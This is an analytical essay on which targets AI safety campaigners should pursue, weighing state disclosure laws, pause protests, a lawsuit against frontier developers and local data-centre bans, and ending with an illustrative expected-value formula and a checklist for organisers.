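In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. State officials from both parties, child-safety groups and AI safety groups lobbied against the clause, and on 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had promoted the clause, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. AI safety groups were one part of a broad alliance, so they can claim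 only some of the credit.

The vote left states free to regulate companies but did not itself regulate any. California's governor signed SB 53 that September, a year after vetoing a stronger bill, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), published by the payments industry publication The Paypers, summarises both laws. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives them only 72 hours to report.

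Supporters won these laws mainly by drafting bills and lobbying legislators, with some public pressure. They had to compromise, as in New York, where the legislature passed a bill with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation but the governor negotiated the maximum down to $1 million. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

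Both laws mainly require disclosure and do not limit how powerful a model can be. Still, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, including whether outsiders helped assess its risks. PauseAI had asked Google DeepMind to do something similar voluntarily, and the law also applies to that company's competitors.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could still override them.

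### A pause, a freeze and a lawsuit

PauseAI UK's main goal is a treaty to pause frontier AI development worldwide. An international agency would decide when companies could safely continue, and any sufficiently large group of countries could veto the release of a superhuman system. Miller thinks governments could enforce the treaty because only a few companies make the most advanced chips. If he is right, the treaty would have a larger direct effect than any other target here, but competing governments would have to agree to it, above all the United States and China.

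More than 300 people marched past AI companies' London offices on 28 February 2026 to ask their chief executives to back a pause, according to PauseAI (2026). About half came with Pull the Plug, a group more concerned with the harm AI already does. Support for PauseAI UK grew quickly in September, after news that AI agents had hacked companies and warnings of a 10 percent chance of human extinction by 2030. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up within days. More than 70 British parliamentarians pressed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support international safeguards on superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026).

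About 1,000 people marched to Downing Street on 21 November to demand a treaty, CiudadCCS reported in *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. Miller had written earlier in the year that the group's protests were doubling in size about every seven months. At that rate, roughly 700 people would have marched. Even if all the marchers had joined in September, they were at most about one in 20 of that month's new supporters.

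Britain still has no law specifically about AI, and its prime minister could open talks on a pause but not impose one on other countries. Miller described one way a pause might happen, in which an AI disaster brings a million people onto the streets and forces the government to negotiate. The reader who questioned his turnout figures put the chance of this at about 0.5 percent, by multiplying a 50 percent chance that protests keep doubling, a 10 percent chance of a disaster alarming enough to multiply the crowds, and a 10 percent chance that the government then acts. These figures are guesses, and a pause could come about in other ways.

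In the United States, climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders founded Irreplaceable in August 2026. The group wants Congress to regulate AI, and it wants development frozen in the meantime. Congress has not passed a freeze. Irreplaceable held a national walkout on 20 October, with rallies in 50 cities and on campuses. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported about two dozen people at the San Francisco rally. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists Stop the AI Race and the Sunrise Movement, the youth climate group, among the partners.

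Another partner, the consumer group Public Citizen, has also gone to court. On 12 November it and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They want a judge to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

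Unlike the Keystone XL lawsuits, this case has no permit or official review to challenge, so the plaintiffs need the judge to stop an industry directly. That is an ambitious use of a business-practices law, but the case is less than a month old and no court has ruled on its merits.

### Data centres

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI, are the closest physical parallel to a pipeline. They need land, electricity and often water, and a town can refuse to allow them. Neighbours can therefore oppose a data centre without a view on superintelligence, much as a Nebraska rancher could oppose Keystone XL without worrying about the climate.

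In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved limits on future data centres by about two to one (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*). Voters in Monterey Park, California, later banned data centres by 10,321 votes to 1,362 (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*).

In the 3 November elections, 10 states had 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided against data centres in all but one. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Some Ohio towns banned all data centres,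 while others banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. An organiser quoted in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) said several of these measures passed with more than 70 percent of the vote.

*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the ballot measures on data centres, and that 77 percent of voters overall opposed data centres. Its claim that voters banned or halted construction everywhere except Harwood is too strong, because some of the questions in Illinois and New Jersey were only advisory, and one Wisconsin measure only requires voters to approve any development costing more than $450 million.

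Voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, water and pollution. An organiser in northern Florida told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door. Trapnell also mentions noise and the land the buildings take up, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds local control. These are reporters' and organisers' accounts, not exit polls, but none lists the danger of losing control of AI among voters' main reasons.

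Substitution is at least as serious a problem here as it was for the pipeline. Ohio already has more than 200 operating data centres, and a company that cannot build in one town there can try another town, state or country. A local ban therefore protects the town but probably does little to slow AI. Statewide bans would be harder to avoid. The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine support pausing construction, and in an October poll 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban. But governors would usually need their legislatures to agree, and companies could still build in other states.

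### Joining the local fights

AI safety groups disagree about whether to join these fights. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First wants them to. He argued in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with larger groups. He expects hundreds of people to come to a protest about jobs, surveillance, children or data centres, but not to one about extinction. John Sherman, who runs GuardRail Now, cares most about extinction but thinks campaigners must "take side roads to get to the destination". In a 2025 poll cited in the same article, extinction came last among people's worries about AI in every demographic group, which supports both men's reading of public opinion.

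Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, fears that a coalition with so many causes would drop extinction risk from its demands, and that demands that draw crowds often make poor policy. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, told Transformer that such an alliance would be "overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstand the problem. He cited data centres' water use as an example of something the two sides cannot agree on.

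PauseAI's branches have taken positions in between. PauseAI US welcomes people with any concern about AI as long as they support its proposed solutions. It also tries hard to stay bipartisan, because its organising director, the former climate campaigner Felix de Simone, saw climate change become a party issue. PauseAI UK talks more about future AI than present harms, and Miller thinks that having the demand in the group's name protects that demand from being watered down. The group still shared the February march with Pull the Plug. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that PauseAI Global's chief executive told the crowd, "We do not agree on everything", but said they had all concluded that AI should slow down.

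The two movements already overlap. Before the July march in San Francisco, Trazzi expected about 200 people from 13 groups, and quoted a prediction that around half would come from groups opposed to data centres. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 5 December Pull the Plug and the British climate group Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people through London to demand AI regulation and a halt to data-centre expansion.

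### Insiders

Some of the strongest pressure has come from AI companies' own employees. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They made their request in public, as an outside campaign would, but their influence came from their jobs, because the companies need them and officials can hardly dismiss them as ignorant of the technology.

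Amodei called for a slowdown less than two months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed letting the government block risky training and waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause, so even an insider who shares many of the marchers' fears offers much less than they want.

PauseAI UK also tries to influence Parliament from the inside. It sent a memo to every MP before a parliamentary debate in December 2025 and drafted some of the speeches. It is also campaigning for a law to make developers liable for harm caused by AI, which Miller considers the most useful law Britain could realistically pass soon. Policies won through inside influence can be reversed as easily as a presidential permit. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, one of the insiders' main successes, lasted less than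 15 months before Trump rescinded it.

### Comparing the targets

The ratings below are rough judgments. "Direct effect" means the effect on how quickly or safely companies develop frontier AI, so a ban that spares a town higher electricity bills can still score low. The chances are least certain for targets that depend on national governments, because a serious accident could quickly change politicians' minds.

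| Target | Chance of success | Direct effect | Grounds and main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's safety reports | Fair; partly met | Small | Cheap for the company to grant, but the protest may not have caused the changes |
| Conditional pause by all major developers | Low | None until all agree, then very large | Hassabis is open to it, but a binding promise needs every rival and a way to check |
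| Defeat of the 2025 federal bar | Won | Small by itself | Left states free to regulate, but Congress could try again |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Won | Small to moderate | Compulsory disclosure with low fines; courts or Congress could weaken them |
| San Francisco "AI Emergency" | Very low | Small | Small crowds, and companies could move the work |
| National freeze or global pause | Very low at present | Very large if enforced | Protests are growing, but rival governments would have to agree to a global pause |
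| November 2026 lawsuit | Low | Large while a court order lasted | Asks a lot of a business-practices law, but no court has ruled on the merits |
| Local data-centre bans | High | Small | Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 measures, but companies can build elsewhere; many bans together might raise costs |
| Statewide data-centre pauses | Fair in a few states | Small to moderate | Some new governors are in favour, but legislatures may refuse and other states may welcome the projects |

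## Should an AI safety campaign choose a symbolic target or a material one?

The AI safety targets that campaigners can win have mostly had small direct effects, while those with very large effects, such as a global pause, look out of reach. Organisers in other movements have long disagreed about what to do in this position. Some tell new groups to start with small, practical demands, while others prefer demands that dramatise an injustice, even if the concession itself is worth little.

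### The easy fight

Saul Alinsky, who began organising near the Chicago stockyards in 1939, is the best-known advocate of small, practical demands. In *Rules for Radicals*, he wrote that organisations need issues that are "specific, immediate, and realizable". He argued that people who feel powerless do not spend time working out how to change things, so an organiser first has to show them that they can win. He compared the organiser to a boxing manager, who chooses a fighter's opponents carefully on the way to a title fight.

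Alinsky sometimes staged fights he knew his side would win. His Chicago neighbourhood needed medical care for infants, and he found out that a charity called the Infant Welfare Society would provide it if anyone asked. He kept this to himself and took a committee to the society's offices, where they banged on the desk and would not let the staff speak. The society agreed at once. The committee left convinced that a bigger organisation could win much more.

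The clinic was an easy target, but babies still got medical care. Alinsky thought little of protests that produced only "moral victories". However, he judged early fights by how many recruits they would bring, and wrote that an organiser should lose on purpose if that would bring in more members than winning.

Tyler Johnston, who runs pressure campaigns against AI companies, reasoned in a similar way. He chose the start-up Cognition as an early target partly because it was too small to ignore him. He wanted to build supporters and a reputation before taking on the developers of the largest models. Animal welfare groups had grown this way, starting with local restaurants that served foie gras and working up to McDonald's. But he admitted that AI campaigners have less time.

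### The salt tax

The British government in India taxed salt and banned Indians from collecting their own. Everyone needed salt, and the tax cost some labourers up to two weeks' wages a year. In March 1930 Gandhi and 78 followers set out to walk more than 200 miles to the sea, where he broke the law by scooping up a handful of salt. Other leaders of the independence movement cared more about constitutional questions, and one newspaper found it "difficult not to laugh" at his choice. But millions of people bought illegal salt, and the police made as many as 100,000 arrests.

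Gandhi got little in the settlement a year later. The government released prisoners and let poor people on the coast make salt for their own use, but it kept the salt law and promised nothing on independence.

Mark and Paul Engler, who write about protest movements, still count the campaign as a success. In Waging Nonviolence (2014), they distinguish a demand's instrumental side, the concrete change it would bring, from its symbolic side, how well it shows the public that something is wrong. Every demand has both, but the Englers think the symbolic side matters more when a mass movement is starting. They judge a campaign by whether it wins public support and leaves the movement better able to fight again. According to Progress Pond, they also argue in their 2016 book *This Is an Uprising* that symbolic campaigns can be more effective than instrumental ones for people who want large-scale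 change.

A campaign could pass both of the Englers' tests for years without changing anything. Ed Chambers, Alinsky's successor, complained that activists in the 1960s often failed to ask whether their moral victories led to real change. India became independent only in 1947, 17 years after the Salt March, and historians give some of the credit to the Second World War. The Salt March is good evidence that a small demand can build a large movement, but much weaker evidence for choosing such a demand when the movement may have only a few years.

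### A rough formula

Alinsky and the Englers all wanted a campaign to leave its movement stronger. To weigh that benefit against a direct one, a campaign has to put both on the same scale. This formula is not theirs, and it is only a rough way to do it:

expected value = (chance of winning × direct effect × share not lost to substitution × share that survives reversal) + movement capacity − backlash − forgone work

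The direct effect is what a win would achieve if nobody moved the blocked work elsewhere or later undid the decision. Movement capacity is outside the brackets because a campaign can gain members even when it loses. Those members count only for what they later help to achieve. Backlash covers new opponents and lost trust. Forgone work is what the same people would have achieved if they had pursued neither target.

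Suppose a group can either press one chief executive to promise to pause if every rival does too, or press a state to pass a law requiring an outside safety audit before a company trains a more powerful model there. All the numbers in this table are invented, and the points are only for comparing the two options.

| | Executive's promise | State audit law |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 0.8 | 0.2 |
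| Direct effect | 5 | 100 |
| Share not lost to substitution | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Share that survives reversal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Expected direct benefit** | **1** | **8** |
| Movement capacity | +12 | +4 |
| Backlash | −1 | −2 |
| Forgone work | −2 | −2 |
| **Total** | **10** | **8** |

The promise scores higher than the law, although its expected direct benefit is only an eighth as large. Nearly all of its value comes from the 12 points for movement capacity, and the law would be the better choice if that figure were 9. A real campaign would also find that figure the hardest to estimate. Nobody has measured how many long-term activists even the Keystone XL fight created.

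### When time is short

New members are useful only if there is time for another campaign. Suppose dangerous AI may arrive so soon that the group expects to use only a quarter of its new capacity. The promise's total falls from 10 to 1, but the law's falls only from 8 to 5, so the law is better. With these numbers, the law is better whenever the group expects to use less than three-quarters of the capacity it builds.

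Nobody knows how much time there is. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note, recommends considering both how likely each timeline is and how much good a strategy would do under it. If the group thinks ample time and little time are equally likely, the promise averages 5.5 points and the law 6.5. The group should choose the promise only if it puts the chance of ample time above two-thirds.

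Most past movements had decades to achieve their goals. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, which he says changed the public's mind very quickly. But Transformer points out that campaigners formed their main committee in 1787, that Parliament did not ban the trade until 1807, and that full abolition took about three more decades.

*AI Safety Needs a Different Kind of Movement*, an Effective Altruism Forum article, replies that if AI is about to become catastrophically powerful, building a movement is pointless, but so is nearly everything else, including policy work. It adds that AI might also take decades to reach that level, so some people should build a movement in case it proves useful. The second argument is sound, but the first overlooks how quickly some laws can take effect. California's SB 53 did so about three months after the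 governor signed it, whereas a new recruit may need years to become a good organiser.

Capacity would be valuable even at short notice if an accident suddenly made governments willing to act, because a group that already had members and a clear demand could respond within days. A group that expects this should recruit now and have a draft law ready, because a crowd without one might get only a statement of concern.

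### When the work moves elsewhere

Now suppose that time is short and that companies can also avoid the audit law by training in other states, so the law keeps only 20 percent of its direct effect instead of 80. Its total drops to −1, so the group would do better to work on something else entirely. The promise still scores 1 because it covers the company wherever it trains its models. In this example, the promise is better than the law once more than 60 percent of the training moves to other states.

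A campaign against data centres may lose even more of its effect than that. In July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on some data centres (Fortune, 2026). An economist wrote in the Manhattan Institute's *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums — and Slower Growth* that "if one state doesn't build data centers, another will."

The writer Andy Masley worries about advanced AI but defends data centres against environmental critics. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban on building data centres in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if companies built none of the blocked data centres elsewhere. He adds that restrictions mostly affect data centres that run finished models for customers. Companies train the most advanced models at perhaps a dozen sites, and he knows of no campaign that has blocked one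 of them.

A national freeze on new data centres, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed, would leave companies with fewer places to build. The LessWrong post *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI* argues that a full year's freeze might delay the most advanced AI by only a few months, because existing data centres would keep running and companies would spend the money on research and power supplies instead. This estimate and the one for a ban in one state are both rough, but if they are even approximately right, a national freeze would achieve more than a hundred times as much as the state ban.

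The totals that opponents of data centres report may also overstate the campaigns' effect. An analysis quoted by Platformer found that opponents delayed or blocked at least 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) observes that these campaigns do best against speculative projects that were unlikely to go ahead anyway. A project in Saline, Michigan, backed by OpenAI and Oracle, had enough money to overcome local opposition.

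Substitution is less of a problem for a law that applies to every company selling AI in a state, wherever it trains its models. A company can put a building in Nevada far more easily than it can give up its customers in California. For campaigners who want a state law, which companies it covers may therefore matter as much as what it requires.

### What a small win can do

The main argument for a symbolic target is that it helps recruit people. Alinsky thought people struggled to respond to the hydrogen bomb because a danger that large was outside their experience. People can respond more easily to a data centre at the end of their road than to human extinction caused by AI, which is also outside their experience. Platformer reported that 833 organised groups opposed data centres by early 2026, double the previous count.

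These groups might be a good place to find supporters. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes the local fights as a proxy for wider anxiety about what AI will do to jobs and daily life. Masley doubts this, citing a poll in which people explained in their own words why they opposed data centres and very few mentioned anything like AI safety. The poll is better evidence of people's motives than a commentator's impression, but it does not show that these opponents would refuse to listen to arguments about AI safety. Masley himself sees the backlash as a good opportunity to get more people thinking about AI.

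A win can also persuade people who doubt that protest works. Labor Notes' *Lesson 4*, a guide for union members, advises a group to match its demand to the power it already has, because sceptics need to see a win before they join. AI safety groups especially need visible wins. Anton Leicht points out in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that road safety campaigners can count deaths, while nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. A new law or a signed promise gives members something to celebrate, though it may do nothing to reduce the risk.

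Campaigners can use some symbolic demands to test a leader in public. For example, an executive who has said that AI could kill everyone will find it awkward to refuse a pause that would also bind every rival. If he agrees, campaigners can quote his promise back to him, as the Keystone XL protesters quoted Obama's speeches.

Johnston warns that this kind of pressure can reward companies for improving their image rather than their conduct. When one campaign ran advertisements quoting AI executives who admitted that things could go catastrophically wrong, he feared that executives would respond by keeping quiet about the danger. He prefers to praise companies for partial progress, as an animal welfare group did when the restaurant chain Popeyes promised to treat its chickens better. His approach gives companies a reason to keep improving, but a group that welcomes every small step will find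 it harder to tell the public that the steps are not enough.

A symbolic win may also influence other decision-makers. Foley & Lardner's *New York's AI Data Center Moratorium* predicts that the measure will have little immediate effect on national growth but could signal a broader shift among the states. If many large states followed, substitution would become harder, and a series of small wins could add up to a material one. So far this is only a possibility. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium earlier in 2026, but the governor vetoed it.

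### False comfort and lost trust

Masley worries that symbolic wins will replace useful ones. He imagines one candidate who wants to ban data centres and another who wants to regulate dangerous AI models, and fears that voters would see the ban as the tougher policy. A politician could then support a ban and take credit for dealing with AI. Anyone who later proposed a law on the models would seem to be asking for a second, unnecessary AI law.

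He admits he is unsure about this, and voters may want both a moratorium and a safety law. New York has both, but its governor signed the safety law, the RAISE Act, seven months before the moratorium, so the state's experience cannot show whether a moratorium makes a later safety law harder to pass.

Supporters of moratoriums also defend them as leverage. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) argues that the public can use a ban to win democratic control over AI. This could work if the people bargaining care about safety. But Fortune reported that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed making large data centres invest in the electricity grid, which would help with people's bills but not with the danger of losing control of AI. Jacobin also published a dissenting article, *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), which calls blocking data centres a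 "tempting shortcut" and says the real challenge is building democratic oversight.

A campaign can lose trust if its target has little to do with its real concern. Many people oppose data centres because of claims about water use that Masley considers badly misleading. He argues that if AI safety groups repeated those claims to attract members, they would recruit people who had not thought carefully about AI and give everyone else a reason to dismiss their warnings. He says he knows of no AI safety group that does this.

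In a LessWrong discussion, *Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, one participant proposed supporting local data centre bans if they included a clause against releasing untested AI models. The participant did not think a moratorium was good policy, and did not much mind whether a county had the power to enforce the clause. The aim was to get voters thinking about what an untested model is. This might work, but voters who found out that their allies had never believed in the ban could reasonably feel used. Alinsky also misled his committee, but its members got the clinic they wanted, whereas voters who ban a data centre to save water may not get any of the benefits they expect.

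The Effective Altruism Forum post argues that AI safety people do more harm than good when they rush to correct the public about data centres, because they sound like experts calling everyone else stupid. This is a fair warning about tone, but a group can refuse to repeat a false claim without lecturing people, and it can say which of their complaints it shares.

Critics also fear a political backlash. The LessWrong writer who opposed Sanders's bill thought it would make stronger laws harder to pass by tying AI safety to weak environmental arguments and left-wing populism. But opposition to data centres comes from both parties. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* notes that Nancy Mace, a Republican member of Congress, has supported a moratorium in South Carolina.

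Leicht's version of the worry applies to almost any mass campaign. He thinks senators voted in 2025 against the federal bar on state AI laws because they believed public opposition to it was genuine. He argues that they would have found that opposition easier to ignore if AI safety funders had visibly organised it.

The Effective Altruism Forum author replies that backfire effects are overrated unless protesters turn violent or destructive. Social Change Lab's research on Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads to demand better home insulation, offers some support for this. Transformer reported that the public disliked the roadblocks, but that they brought the issue far more attention and more moderate groups went on to win policy changes. This example shows that unpopular tactics can help, but Insulate Britain was asking for something practical that would have a direct effect,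 so it provides little evidence about targets only loosely connected to the problem.

### Targets that do both

A campaign does not always have to choose. Some requirements for AI companies, such as outside audits or mandatory reporting of serious accidents, are winnable and would also have practical effects. An accident report could help a regulator warn other companies, and an auditor could find a danger that the developer missed. Both requirements help only if someone has the power to act on the findings.

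A modest law can have the same expected direct benefit as a more ambitious one if it is more likely to pass. In the invented example, a reporting duty with 40 percent of the audit law's direct effect would match it if the duty had a 50 percent chance of passing and the audit law had a 20 percent chance.

Companies fiercely opposed even the modest duties in SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required annual outside audits, whistleblower protections and a way to shut down a model in an emergency. The Effective Altruism Forum author concludes from this opposition that safety advocates have little to gain from moderation. That goes too far, because California and New York both passed weaker laws the following year. But California's law, SB 53, left out the compulsory audits, which was an important loss for campaigners.

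The harder problem is that a campaign for such duties may recruit nobody. Leicht argues that transparency rules and whistleblower protections are too small to rally a movement, and a 72-hour reporting deadline seems unlikely to draw a crowd either. He would leave this work to narrow groups with their own members, and cites Encode, a youth organisation that has campaigned on laws against child sexual abuse material.

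Alinsky's advice suggests how to make a dull reporting duty more attractive. He told organisers to campaign against "this slum landlord with this slum tenement" rather than against immorality in general. A demand that a named company explain a particular accident is much easier to understand than a demand for transparency. Once people are angry that the company can legally refuse, a reporting law becomes the obvious next step. However, the campaign would have to wait for a suitable accident, and a bad enough one might come too late.

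A campaign could also divide the work, with marchers calling for a pause while lobbyists draft an audit law. PauseAI UK already does something like this. The two demands need to serve the same goal. Cathy Rogers, a researcher with Social Change Lab, told Transformer that the climate movement's mixture of tactics works because its groups agree on an overall goal. Campaigners on AI's various harms do not yet share an overall goal.

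Leicht warns that a movement may treat any change in its demands as a betrayal, even though useful AI policy keeps changing. A movement formed to stop AI at the level of GPT-4, a 2023 model, would now have an unworkable demand. Campaigners can reduce this risk by making demands that will still make sense after the technology changes. A demand that companies test AI models before releasing them should last longer than a limit on how much computing power a company may use.

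### Questions to ask before choosing

Most of these questions follow from the formula. A campaign will often have to guess the answers, but it should write them down before it starts, when it has less reason to be biased in its own favor.

1. **Who can say yes, and when will they decide?** Labor Notes tells its readers to find out exactly who can fix the problem. If five governments have to agree, the campaign needs a plan for all five.
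2. **What counts as a win?** Members should settle this early, including which compromises they would accept.
3. **What would the company do the next morning?** If it would do the same work in another state, the direct effect is close to zero.
4. **Who could undo the win, and how soon?** A promise can disappear when a chief executive leaves, and an executive order when a president does.
5. **Which later campaign will need the new members?** "Building the movement" is not an answer unless the group can name a later target and there is likely to be time to reach it.
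6. **Would supporters still join if they knew everything the organisers believe?** If not, the group is borrowing their trust and may have to pay it back at a bad moment.
7. **What would these people do otherwise?** Volunteers who would have stayed at home cost the cause little, but a skilled lobbyist who leaves a promising bill costs it a lot.
8. **What will be left if the campaign loses?** A long shot is easier to justify if it leaves behind a trained local group or a draft law.

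### Signs of a bad choice

A quick victory can be a bad sign. If a company agrees within days and changes none of its plans, it probably gave up nothing. Alinsky would not have minded, as long as the win brought in recruits for a harder fight. The group should therefore check whether the people who joined for the first target return for the second. If they came only to stop a data centre and leave afterwards, the group has helped local residents but built little capacity for AI safety.

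It is also worrying when politicians cite the win as a reason to do nothing more, or when the group's own experts avoid repeating its slogans. Some groups' demands will drift. One of Alinsky's organisations in Chicago won all five of its original demands within eight months of its founding, but its leaders were too angry about the city's new policy to notice. Alinsky was pleased, because they had started to want more. An AI safety group whose members want more should check whether they want more safety or now want something else, such as lower electricity bills.

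A group that has bet mainly on recruitment should set a date to review that bet. If its crowds have grown by then but it still cannot name the decision they are meant to influence, it should change its target while it can still use the people it has.
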